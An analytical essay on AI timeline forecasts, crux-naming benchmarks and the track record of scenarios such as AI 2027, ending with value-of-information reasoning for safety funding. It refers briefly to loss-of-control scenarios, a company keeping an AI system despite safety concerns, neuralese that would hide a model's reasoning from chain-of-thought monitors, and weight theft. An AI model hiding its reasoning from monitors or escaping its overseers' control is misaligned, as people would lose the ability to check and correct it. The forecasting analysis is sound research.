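In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR improved its test and measured new models, both cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

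FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original forecast, revised its own estimate less after the same spring's events. Its *AI 2027 Update* moves the median arrival date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. FutureSearch still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with governments to slow progress, though it had become less sure by how much.

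*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledges that using time horizons to forecast when the automated coder will arrive has "huge weaknesses", and adds two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, the preferred method, extrapolates *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

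This version has a different crux, which is today's uplift. If an automated coder needs an uplift of 32 instead of 20, the wait grows by less than four months, so the exact threshold hardly matters. But if the uplift today is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest believable figure, the wait is 44 months. The 1.04 is the low end of the results of a METR experiment, which METR itself thinks came out too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, put their own uplift at about 4. These estimates are far apart, but researchers can at least measure today's uplift, unlike the horizon of a system that doesn't exist.

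All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is some evidence, but the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views. Kokotajlo and Lifland also still forecast different dates despite sharing a model. A reader commented on the August update that their dates for a later milestone were no closer together than before, and one of the team replied that this was causing him "angst".

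The November revision was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, based on METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In August, even the most aggressive settings, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, everyone on the team thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

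As part of its case, the team kept only the old simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the median date later, because it implied slower growth between the two months. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Filtering is a sensible way to learn from a surprise, but it is risky with a surprise this big. The remaining runs are at the edge of what the team thought possible, and they may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. The team looked for the mistake in its model but reached no firm conclusion, so it is hard to put much weight on the model's February forecast after it missed November's figure so badly.

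The evidence also has another possible explanation. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning (training that rewards a model for solving problems). Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and it may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

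The two explanations imply different values of *r*. Suppose a company's doubling time falls from six months to three. If the cause was a one-off improvement in training, the next ten doublings take 30 months. If the cause is AI doing the research, later doublings should be shorter still, and if each takes 10% less time than the last, the next ten take under 20 months. The next year of data should help to separate the explanations, because Anthropic's trend should keep steepening if AI is doing the research and stay straight if the improvement was a one-off. Until then, outsiders can't do much to tell them apart. Even METR, which saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

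In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thought the report should not have surprised anyone who had been listening to the companies talk about their own pace.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Kwa lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in forecasts like his. A 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra illustrates the effect of getting it wrong. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI and arrived at a median date of 2050. According to a later assessment by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, she was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30%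 a year, largely because of one paper about one task, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows less than fourfold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. Outsiders estimate algorithmic progress partly as the growth in capabilities that computing power doesn't explain, so if they overestimated computing power, they probably underestimated algorithmic progress.

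This supports models in which software accounts for most of the progress, as it does in Kwa's. It also means a limit on the size of training runs would slow progress less than people thought. Chips still matter, because researchers need them to test new algorithms, and Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Estimates of how much algorithms have improved also depend on the measure used. Judging progress only by *pretraining loss*, which shows how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, would miss most of what reinforcement learning added. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of capabilities (149 against 137).

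Some algorithms also help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. If computing power stopped growing, part of the measured progress in algorithms would stop too, which weakens the case that software alone could produce runaway growth. Davidson thinks the effect is small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and the size of their models changes little in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

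### Facts and modelling choices

Some of these sensitivities concern facts that somebody could measure, and others concern how to build the model.

| Change | Effect on the forecast | Could measurement settle it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of equal length instead of shrinking ones (AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings) | Automated coder five years later | No, because both fit the data so far |
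| A smaller speed-up from partly automated research (AI 2027 model to AI Futures Model) | Superhuman coder about two years later | Partly, though much of the change corrected mistakes |
| Faster time-horizon growth and a lower requirement (April 2026) | Automated coder about a year and a half earlier | Yes for the growth, no for the requirement |
| A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI at Anthropic (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, where Kokotajlo had even odds before 2029 | Yes, with access to Anthropic's data |
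| β of 0.9 (Kwa's model) | 99% automation in 2034 instead of 2032 | In principle, but estimates are poor |

Better measurements would help resolve factual cruxes. Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies over time and testing older models on the work people now give to newer ones, which would show how quickly capability turns into automation. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate from good uplift studies conducted every six months than from time horizons, if such studies existed.

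When curves fit the past data equally well, more data of the same kind won't show which one to use. The forecaster can run the model with each curve and publish all the dates, with the weight she gives to each. If one curve gives 2028 and the other 2049, publishing only an average of about 2038 would hide the disagreement and give a date that neither curve predicts.

Takeoff forecasts depend even more on modeling choices than forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected disputes about how to model takeoff to matter more than evidence about any particular input. Forecasters also differ in what they choose to forecast. Since August the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible, whereas FutureSearch counts government friction among the reasons for its later date. Part of the gap between their dates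 therefore comes from this choice rather than from a disagreement about AI.

A sensitivity analysis also can't test what the modellers left out. Until August 2026, a company in the AI Futures Model could benefit from a better algorithm without first spending time training a new model with it. Adding the training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. No slider controlled training time, so moving the sliders couldn't have shown this effect.

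## Can people or AI systems name the important cruxes in advance?

In the one large test so far, the best AI systems were only slightly better than chance at naming useful cruxes for betting-market questions that resolve within months. The test did not include people. Most of the cruxes that experts have named for AI's long-run future are still unresolved, so the best evidence about human foresight comes from scenario writers whose predictions for specific dates can now be checked.

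Naming a crux in advance requires predicting both that a question will be answered and that the answer will matter. For example, a restaurant's accountant may correctly predict that a food critic will visit in March but be wrong about whether the review will bring in diners.

### Letting a market keep score

Dai and colleagues built the benchmark CruxBench from 293 questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. They left out sport, cryptocurrency and weather, and kept only markets that had lasted at least 60 days and attracted a reasonable amount of money. For each question, they randomly picked a period of up to 30 days and gave eight language models the same news articles, at most ten, all from before the period began. Without searching the web, each model then wrote one yes-or-no question whose answer should arrive during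 the period and shed light on the main question.

Another model later looked up the answer and when the news came out. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model 92.6% of the time. They compared the market's average price over the 24 hours before the news with its average over the 24 hours after. The score is the KL divergence between the two prices, which on average equals the value of information. A question that nobody could settle scored zero, so a model gained nothing by asking vague questions.

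Prices also move when nothing in particular has happened, so a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Picking an hour at random would have scored 0.007 bits on average, while using the whole price history to always pick the hour with the biggest change would have scored 0.129 bits.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.014 and GPT-5.4 with 0.013. The other five models scored between 0.009 and 0.012, which was not significantly different from random timing. In a market that starts at 50%, the score for random timing (0.007) corresponds to a move to about 55%, the best model's score (0.016) to a move to 57%, and the score for perfect hindsight (0.129) to a move to 71%. The best model got about 7% of the way from random timing to perfect hindsight. No model could have matched perfect hindsight, because some of the biggest moves came from surprises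 that no news article hinted at.

The scores seem to measure a real ability. Across the eight models, they correlated at 0.90 with an index of general capability that combines more than 50 other tests, and at 0.76 with the models' accuracy at forecasting the same 293 questions. Eight models is a small sample, but random scores would be unlikely to produce such strong correlations. All eight are older than the best models of December 2026, which would probably score higher. Dai and colleagues couldn't easily include the newest models, because those might have learned the outcomes in training.

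The team also tested whether the cruxes would help a forecaster. Three other models forecast each main question twice, once from the news articles alone and once after also learning a crux and its eventual answer. The team measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. Learning the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 and their answers improved the score from 0.198 to 0.176.

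Those forecasters had information from the future, which real forecasters don't have, so the improvement shows how useful the answers were, not how well anyone could have forecast at the time. The size of the improvement also differed between models with similar market scores. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only a little. Many of its high-scoring questions were about whether someone would announce something or express an intention, and such statements can move a market even when they are weak evidence of what will eventually happen.

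### "Arrested" or "charged"?

After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, Polymarket took bets on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Five models generated questions about whether the police would arrest a suspect or, in some versions, identify or charge one. On 25 October the French authorities announced two arrests, the market's probability of a return rose from about 24% to 43%, and these questions scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated a question about whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and the question scored 0.002 bits.

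Small differences in wording were common. Among pairs of very similar cruxes that both contained a numerical threshold, 84% used different numbers.

The "charged" question scored badly because other news revealed its answer first, but that doesn't make it a bad question. If a trader had somehow learned on 21 October that the police would charge a suspect within weeks, she would have known nearly everything that other traders later learned from the arrests. CruxBench rewards naming the earliest public sign of a change, which is the right way to judge someone who watches for warnings. It is less suitable for judging which facts are worth paying to discover early.

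A single score also depends heavily on luck. One market was on whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans, then in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. Llama-3.1-8B, among the weakest models tested, asked whether the members would do anything in public as NewJeans, and scored 0.502 bits when the group announced its return on 12 November. Gemini 3.1 Pro sensibly asked whether anyone would announce a new release, fan event or performance, but scored 0.0007 bits because nobody did before the deadline. Dai and colleagues therefore treat only a model's average as meaningful.

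### What the market test leaves out

Prices move for many reasons at once. If the police announce an arrest on the day that a jewel turns up at an auction house, the question about arrests gets credit for the price change from both events. Averaging over 293 markets reduces this problem, and comparing the result with random timing accounts for ordinary drift. Neither step can separate the effect of a crux from the effect of other news that tends to arrive with it.

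The test probably undervalues questions whose answer is no. In 64.2% of cases the answer was no simply because the event had not happened by the deadline. Traders usually expect this before the deadline. If a company has said nothing after 25 days of a 30-day period, the price has already fallen, so comparing the day before the deadline with the day after misses most of the change.

The paper's appendix also reports a discouraging result. Across all eight models, the answer to the crux was yes 32.4% of the time when the main event eventually happened and 29.5% of the time when it didn't, so knowing that the answer was yes was almost no help in predicting the outcome. The gap was 11 or 12 percentage points for the three strongest models, but with so few cases even that could be chance. The comparison somewhat underrates the models, because it assumes that a yes always makes the main event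 more likely. "Will the talks collapse?" can be an excellent crux for a peace deal, but a yes makes the deal less likely, so questions like this reduce the gap.

For AI scenarios, the biggest limitation is the kind of question tested. Every market had closed by March 2026, and the team dropped periods in which the price stayed within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. A sceptic's 0.1% estimate of extinction risk falls well inside that excluded range. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct, so the price of such a market would be a poor guide to what people believe. A model that is good at spotting next month's news about a crime may or may not be good at spotting which fact about alignment will matter in ten years.

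### Can a model foresee its own disagreements?

A funder who asks a language model for a forecast may also want to know what the answer depends on. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model's reply can be trusted.

The test relies on a model giving somewhat different answers when it gets the same question several times. Something counts as a crux if the model's repeated forecasts differ on it and the other answer might have changed the conclusion. If every forecast assumes that an airline has plenty of cash, cash isn't a crux for that model, even if it is important to the airline.

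The main experiment used 59 games from the American college basketball tournament of March 2026. Before the tournament, an AI agent wrote three scouting reports on each team, each in the style of a different kind of analyst. A model then forecast each game nine times, each time reading a different combination of one report on each team. For each game, a model compared all 36 pairs of forecasts and listed the factual questions on which each pair disagreed. Separately, the forecasting model read all the scouting reports and predicted what such forecasts would disagree about.

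For Iowa State's game against Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while a crux from the actual forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on 7 March.

To compare the lists, the researchers took 25 cruxes from each and sorted all 50 into groups, putting cruxes together if they were the same question in different words. The *overlap*, the share of groups containing cruxes from both lists, averaged 13.4%.

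That number means little by itself, because a crux that resembles no other forms a group of one, and such a group can never contain both lists. So the researchers kept the groups as they were and shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" among the 50 cruxes. This is the *permutation baseline*. After a shuffle, a group of *c* cruxes contains both labels with probability

1 − 2 × C(25, *c*) / C(50, *c*)

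where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* things from *n*. That gives 0 for a group of one, 51% for a group of two and 77% for a group of three. Averaged over the groups that actually formed, the shuffled overlap was 39.2%, about three times the real one. The real overlap was below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games.

A second experiment used 15 questions from Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts of each. The overlap was 39.9% against a baseline of 70.9%.

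### What "worse than a shuffle" means

The shuffle shows how much the lists would overlap if both were samples from the same pool of questions. The actual overlap was lower, which means that the two lists contain different kinds of question. It doesn't mean that the model would have done better by naming questions at random, because the shuffle doesn't simulate guessing without any knowledge of basketball. The difference also doesn't show that the model's list is wrong, since free throws may well decide a game even if all nine forecasts agree about them.

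In the basketball experiment, 91% of the discovered cruxes gave a specific figure, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. But when Reber and colleagues asked the model to predict equally specific cruxes, the overlap stayed at about 17%. The overlap's gap below the baseline narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 points only because the baseline fell. Grouping the cruxes more loosely or switching to other models didn't close the gap either.

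The explanation may lie partly in how the forecasts came to differ. Each basketball forecast was based on only one report on each team, so two forecasts could disagree about a figure that one report mentioned and the other left out. A model that reads every report has no reason to treat that figure as uncertain. The Metaculus forecasts drew on their own web searches, while the model predicting the cruxes saw only the text of the question. It could hardly have predicted that some forecasts would emphasize a rival airline's bankruptcy.

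The experiment also doesn't show how important the missed cruxes were. It counts every disagreement equally, even those between two forecasts that picked the same winner, and nobody measured how much a forecast's probability would have changed if it had taken the other side of a disagreement. If the missed cruxes were mostly trivia about turnovers, a person using the model would lose little by just asking it to name the cruxes.

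Still, models predicted the cruxes of their own forecasts at most slightly better than those of another model's forecasts. Reading one finished forecast was a better guide to the cruxes than asking a model in advance. Cruxes taken from a single basketball forecast overlapped by 18.8%, against a baseline of 25.1%, and on Metaculus they did about as well as the baseline.

The study involved no human forecasters, so it gives no direct evidence about people. People may have an advantage because they remember their own reasoning from one day to the next, which a model starting afresh can't do. But the superforecasters' quick ratings of the conditional-trees questions for 2030 didn't match their careful ones, which suggests that people also find out what matters to them partly by working through the questions. A similar test on people would be easy to run. The organisers could ask a group to list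 the questions on which its members will disagree, have everyone write a forecast alone, and then compare the list with the written reasons.

### Did scenario writers get the trends right?

Scenario writers have been naming important developments for years, and two of their efforts are old enough to check. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that starts in 2022. He later led the work on *AI 2027*.

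*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by an outside reader, grades the forecast's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were completely right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. As one would expect, accuracy fell each year, from seven of nine predictions completely right for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024.

For comparison, the annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the following year and then grades them publicly. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) came true. Kokotajlo did a little better, at 54%, and predicted up to three years ahead, but the two sets of predictions may have differed in difficulty.

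*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the *AI 2027* team's self-assessment from February 2026, estimates how fast each quantity moved relative to the scenario. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, in October, so on this measure reality moved at about a third of the predicted speed. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best real score was 74.5%.

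Overall, the team put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure depends a lot on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the team averaged within each category first. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The team's choice is reasonable because computing power matters less than what AI can do with it.

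In August the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and got 70–90%. Part of the rise may be because the team dropped some older predictions, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. By November its forecasts had moved even closer to the scenario's dates.

*AI 2027* predicted trends well, and other forecasters shared some of its errors about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

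### Did they foresee the turning points?

Forecasting a trend takes little more than extrapolation, which fails at turning points. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay correctly described a series of turning points, in which AI moved from predicting text to chatting, then to writing notes to itself before answering, then to working as an agent. In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said that at each stage he asked what the obvious next step would be with the technology that already existed. He thinks he was lucky to get the years right.

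His predictions about how people would react were much less accurate. He expected AI propaganda to flood the internet and political groups to retreat to separate versions of it with their own software. Neither happened to nearly that extent. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but the factories were late and the shortage got worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, whereas the essay had predicted this for mid-2024.

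He sometimes predicted an outcome correctly but was wrong about how it would happen. He thought companies would create agents by training language models to play games such as *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. Someone who had treated success at *Diplomacy* as a crux for when useful agents would arrive would have been misled, because an AI played the game well in 2022, years before those agents existed.

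The table shows how some of the main events in *AI 2027* compare with what has happened since.

| In *AI 2027* | When | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over much of the work of coding | Early 2026 | Happened roughly on time |
| China merges its AI research under state control | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| A company keeps its best model from the public, partly because of what it could do as a hacker | January 2027 | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026 |
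| China steals the leading model's weights | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| The leading company adopts neuralese | March 2027 | Not yet due, though OpenAI took a small step towards it in September 2026 |
| A committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 | October 2027 | Not yet due |

The last three rows contain the events that most affect how the story ends. Every grading of *AI 2027* so far has therefore covered only the events leading up to them. A team could predict all of those earlier events correctly and still be wrong about which later choice matters.

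Hacking is the most impressive match among the events that were due. In the scenario, training a model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had found the story far-fetched in 2025, reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws. It also reported that Anthropic described this ability as a by-product of general improvements in coding and reasoning. The match covers the mechanism as well as the timing, which makes it harder to get right by luck.

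The political parallels are less close. In February 2026 the American defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop certain limits on the use of its models, and a federal judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch compares this with a passage in which people sympathetic to AI safety are pushed aside at OpenBrain in May 2027. Both involve treating concern about safety as a kind of disloyalty. But in the scenario, individuals lose influence inside a company that works closely with the government, whereas in reality the government acted against a whole company. Few people who read the passage in 2025 would have predicted what happened in 2026.

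China is the clearest miss, and it matters because the race with China is what makes the committee's vote so difficult. *Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the same mistake by giving that race a central place. In a discussion of *How did Leopold do?*, a review of the essay's predictions, one reader argues that the Chinese government has been hindering its own AI companies by discouraging or delaying imports of Nvidia's chips. By this account, Beijing cares more about building its own chip industry than about winning a race to powerful AI. The scenario also gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while in February the team estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

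Both scenarios generally predicted the next technical step better than they predicted how governments and the public would respond. Two scenarios that share an author can't establish a general rule. But if the pattern holds, branch points like the one in *AI 2027*, which depends on a committee of ten people, will be harder to forecast than technical progress.

### Have any expert cruxes resolved?

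The most direct test of the conditional-trees interviews would be to wait for the questions to resolve and see whether people change their forecasts as much as they said they would. In August 2024, ten of the questions that McCaslin and colleagues collected opened to the public on Metaculus. None of the questions due by 2030 is known to have resolved yet.

The first questions to resolve will also give a distorted picture. For example, the question of whether AI systems will shut many people out of things like voting or their bank accounts by 2030 could resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. Someone who checks questions like this in 2028 will see mostly yeses, and could overestimate how well the experts foresaw problems. The question about revenue doubling every two years has the opposite bias, because one bad period could settle it as a no long before a yes was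 possible.

One question from the study of worried and sceptical forecasters does look settled: whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. In 2023, the median sceptic said that if it did, they would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%. The researchers could now ask the same people for their current forecasts. If the sceptics have moved to 1%, they were wrong about their own cruxes, but if they are still at 0.12%, they correctly predicted that this result would not change their minds. Other news since 2023 could also have affected their forecasts, so the researchers would need to ask what caused any change.

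### Grading with the answers in hand

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know.

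A written, dated prediction keeps people from misremembering what it said, but a grader can still interpret it generously. *AI 2027* said that companies would update their models "frequently", and its authors counted this as correct because new versions were coming out more often. One reader of the February grading had taken the word to mean retraining every day or week, and would have given it a B. Either reading was possible in 2025, and the grader chose one after seeing what happened.

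The choice of categories also affects the success rate. In April 2026, an independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* listed 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as emerging or too early to test. Leaving out those 22 raises the success rate to 87%. The tracker has no category for wrong predictions, so a failed one can only be listed as behind.

Kokotajlo's interview illustrates how hard it is to count one's own prediction as wrong. He accepts that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but adds that its effect could be as large as he predicted without anybody noticing. He may be right, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. If so, the prediction should count as neither a hit nor a miss.

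Hindsight probably makes predictions of turning points look more accurate than they were, and does so more than for trends. A passage about politics can match dozens of possible events, whereas a benchmark score of 74.5% doesn't depend on what the grader thinks of the author. FutureSearch says it can't measure how many of a story's details were right. A fairer method would be to write several alternatives to each passage at the same time as the scenario, each about as plausible as the original, and later have graders compare the whole set with events without knowing which passages are original. If the originals matched events no better than the alternatives, the resemblance would come from the reader's interpretation.

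Even a fair grading of this kind would test only whether the predicted events happened. *AI 2027* seldom marks which events its ending depends on, so much of its success so far shows skill at imagining the near future, which is different from skill at recognising cruxes.

The record does support the more modest claim that writing a scenario raises new questions. In 2021, Kokotajlo reached the point in his story where chatbots were everywhere, and only then wondered what they would say about their own feelings and how companies would train them to answer. His answer was only partly right, but the question turned out to matter.

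### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also fail because people believed it. If a newspaper reports that a restaurant is about to close, its regulars may rush to save it. The report may also cause the closure, if suppliers respond by demanding cash.

The arithmetic is simple when a warning works against itself. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of losing its model weights to thieves if nobody warns it. Suppose also that each percentage point in a published forecast frightens it into security measures that cut the risk by half a point. If the forecast is *f*, the risk becomes

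60% − 0.5*f*

A forecaster who publishes 60% brings the risk down to 30%, and so looks badly wrong. The only forecast that comes true is 40%, the solution to *f* = 60% − 0.5*f*. But publishing 40% leaves the company at higher risk than publishing 60%. A forecaster who wants to be accurate and one who wants to prevent the theft should therefore publish different numbers, unless the second also cares about being believed next time.

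*AI 2027* is clearly meant to affect events. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The team's *AI 2040* is openly a proposal, not a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain. Alexander hopes researchers will remember neuralese as a fatal decision, so that the forecast helps prevent the outcome it describes.

A scenario can also help cause the events it describes. An official who reads in a scenario that China is about to nationalise its AI companies may decide that America has to race, and China may respond by nationalising them. An AI company might treat the dates in a popular scenario as a schedule that its investors expect it to keep.

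All this makes the remaining predictions harder to grade. If nobody steals a leading model's weights in 2027, the authors may have been wrong, or their readers may have improved security in response. Any forecaster can claim that a failed prediction helped prevent the event, so the claim needs evidence, such as a record of a company changing its security because of the scenario. The team's newer dates are also hard to grade, because they assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow it down in 2027, those dates will never be tested.

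## How does work on cruxes improve forecasts and safety decisions?

Resolving a crux improves a decision only if someone chooses differently as a result. A forecaster can learn the answer to an important question, become much more accurate, and still give the same advice. Someone deciding which AI safety work to fund therefore needs to know whether learning the answer would affect which work they fund, and whether that work could change the answer.

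### What an answer is worth

The *decision value of information* is how much the expected result of a decision improves if the decision-maker learns the answer to a question before choosing. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out the idea in 1966.

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. Project A would improve the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and project B would develop tools for reading its internal activity. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that future models will still have to write out their plans. The values below are invented and are in whatever units she uses to measure safety.

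| | Models still write out their plans (60%) | They no longer need to (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project A** | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| **Project B** | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

If she has to choose now, she should pick A, for an expected value of 6.8. If she could first learn how future models will reason, she would pick A in one case and B in the other, for an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2

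The answer is therefore worth up to 2.4. All of that value comes from the 40% of cases in which the answer keeps her from choosing the wrong project, since 0.4 × (8 − 2) = 2.4.

We can add a third project, which protects model weights from theft and is worth 11 if models write out their plans and 9 if they don't. It is the best choice in both cases, so knowing whether they do has no value for this decision. The answer still has the same value in bits, because it is as informative as before.

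A real study might also get the answer wrong. If the funder can choose only A or B, a study that is right 80% of the time is worth 1.2, half as much as a certain answer. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. If it reported that models will stop writing out their plans, the chance of that would rise only from 40% to 50%. The two projects are equally good at 50%, so she would have no reason to switch.

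If waiting for an answer lowers the value of both projects by more than about 26%, the funder does better to choose A today.

These calculations assume that she cares only about the average result. For people who also care about risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes how much an answer raises expected utility (a score for how much someone wants each outcome) from the most that someone should pay for it. The paper advises against using the rise in expected utility to compare answers across different decisions when attitudes to risk matter.

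### Changing the answer

Learning how a committee will vote lets people prepare for the result, while persuading a member may change it. The value of trying to change a branch is roughly

chance of reaching the branch point × change in the probability of the better branch × difference between the outcomes

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the United States and China will seriously negotiate a deal to slow down AI. If tested inspection equipment were ready, the chance of a lasting deal would rise from 30% to 50%. If such a deal is worth 100 units, the equipment is worth 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2 units. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that AI companies will face a choice about whether to race to automate research. Competitive pressure is so strong that a campaign against racing would raise the chance of restraint by only one percentage point. If restraint is also worth 100 units, the campaign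 is worth 0.90 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.9 units.

The rare branch is the better target here because people can influence it. But the ranking depends on guesses. If the chance of serious negotiations is 4% instead of 10%, the equipment is worth 0.8 units, less than the campaign. A funder should also divide each option's value by its cost, since inspection equipment might cost far more than a campaign.

### Writing the plan out

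Those guesses are easier to make when a plan's steps are explicit. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. If the writer can't produce such a scenario, that is a strong reason to doubt the proposal.

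The proposal to "win the race" to human-level AI tends to fail. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead over China. The winner could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology or enjoy a year of economic growth, and each choice leads to a very different story. Retraining programmes for displaced workers have a different problem, because an AI that can do all office work may soon learn the workers' new jobs.

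The test can also show that a reasonable policy misses the main danger. Suppose that in 2026 Congress makes AI developers strictly liable for harm, and then the events of *AI 2027* unfold. OpenBrain still has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with DeepCent two months behind, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects a choice between losing the race and losing control. The team accepts that liability might help in other futures, for example by discouraging companies from releasing models that criminals could misuse. It suggests that supporters of such a policy find a future in which it matters, then ask how likely that future is and how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to imagine it.

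The team's best example comes from writing its next scenario, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing, the team realised that a robust agreement would need ways for each country to check how the other was using its chips, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology. The team says this also changed its policy priorities in the present.

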